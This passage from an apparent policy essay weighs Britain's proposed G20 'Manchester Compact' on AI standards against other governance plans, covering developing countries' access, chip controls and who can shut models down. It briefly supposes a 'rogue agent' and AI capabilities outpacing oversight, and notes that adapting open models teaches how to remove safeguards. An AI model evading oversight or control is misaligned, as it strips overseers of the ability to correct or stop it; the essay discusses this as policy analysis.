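The newest plan comes from Britain, which takes over the presidency of the G20 this month. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted the group to agree on common principles and standards for AI, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026), a Danish news report. Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) gives more detail of the resulting "Manchester Compact", which has four aims:

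- people stay in control of AI, and can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors"

Burnham gave some detail on the third aim when he answered questions in Parliament on 30 November. In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister suggests that independent experts might work inside the AI companies. He also says that Britain has no monopoly on wisdom and is only starting a conversation.

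The G20 is a better forum than the autumn's two calls in one respect, because the United States and China both belong to it. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Argentina and the African Union are also members, but Bangladesh, Barbados and Fiji are not. South Africa is a member, but Trump said in November 2025 that he would not invite it to the Miami summit, where Burnham's discussion is due to begin. If he keeps to that, the discussion will start without the African government that has the most detailed proposal for checking frontier models.

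The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico analysis, reports that Burnham hopes to unite rich countries around common AI standards, much as Gordon Brown did for finance after the 2008 crash, during the last British presidency. Brown's 2009 summit set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among 24 countries and territories and several international bodies. About 70 other jurisdictions can comment through regional groups but do not sit on the board. An AI body that followed this pattern would have more Southern members than the Paris Call, but it would still leave most developing countries to adopt standards that others had written.

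The table sets the compact beside other plans.

| Plan | Who would decide | Who would have duties | What other countries would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Compact | The G20, by consensus | Mainly frontier developers | Expertise from Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Guterres's framework | UN members | Developers and governments, voluntarily | Support for countries that lack the means |
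| Call for Control | Possibly a new international institution | Companies and governments | Trusted evaluation in every region |
| Trager and colleagues | A board of states with and without frontier industries | National regulators, and developers through them | Access to markets, and possibly chips, once certified |
| Draft compute treaty | At first, the United States and China | Anyone with more than 16 H100s | Normally, chip sales between members |

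The first three plans have no expiry dates, but they also set no limits, so a country risks little by supporting them. The compact's duties fall on the companies nearest the frontier, which meets one of the critics' main demands, although Britain has not proposed a threshold.

Its weakest point is access. In September Burnham spoke of the transparency and access "we" need to prepare, which seems to mean government access to information about models, while Southern governments usually mean access to the technology. Britain is offering other countries its institute's help, which could be useful to a regulator with two staff. But Britain could withdraw the offer at any time, and the announcement includes no fund, chips or vote for countries outside the G20. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting schools, hospitals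 and councils at home. That is roughly a fifth of what Guterres wants to raise for all developing countries.

The timetable is also short. Britain's institute is to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting, so one country's experts will have written the first draft. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. This avoids imposing a British statute on other countries, but it means Burnham will ask their governments to accept duties that his own Parliament has not yet enacted.

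Britain could improve the compact cheaply by letting the African Union and a few small states help draft the standards, requiring tests in languages other than English, and opening the agreement to every UN member on the same terms. A fund would cost more, and a guaranteed right to buy chips would need American consent.

### Who can switch it off?

None of these designs settles the conflict over control. Critics want ministries to own their chips and run downloaded models that no foreigner can cut off, and they see access without control as another form of dependence. Safety advocates fear this arrangement because nobody could recall a model that proved dangerous, and each new copy would give thieves another target.

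Sharing know-how raises the same difficulty. An engineer who learns to adapt an open model for Swahili-speaking nurses has learned much of what it takes to remove the model's safeguards. Refusing to train such engineers would leave their countries permanently reliant on foreign staff, but if they were trained widely, more people could misuse a powerful model.

Burnham argued for caution in Parliament, saying developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". His adviser, the AI Security Institute, had just warned him that AI systems' capabilities could "advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Critics will ask who decides which actors are good. Under the abandoned American quotas, Haiti and Sudan were in the group that Washington would normally refuse.

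Stanciuc reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies that signed the Paris Call promised shutdown mechanisms. A shutdown switch in San Francisco might protect Bridgetown from a rogue agent, but it could also be used to turn off a Bridgetown hospital's AI system during a political dispute. The switch that Mottley wants for her own government would not prevent such a shutdown.

Shared control would help a little. For example, an agreement might let a supplier suspend a regional data centre for fourteen days in an emergency. Service would then resume unless an independent panel agreed that the danger was real. This would give safety advocates time to act. It would also assure a ministry that no single government could cut it off for long, but only if the supplier obeyed the panel.

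Negotiators could also agree to release models in stages. Security teams in every region would use a powerful new model first, to repair the flaws it could find, and others could download it once testers judged the remaining danger low. Those others would always get new models later, as they would have under the American quotas. A six-month delay might matter little to a clinic in Lusaka, but it would matter much more to a government that feared the states with earlier access. Such governments have the strongest reasons to want models that nobody else can switch off.
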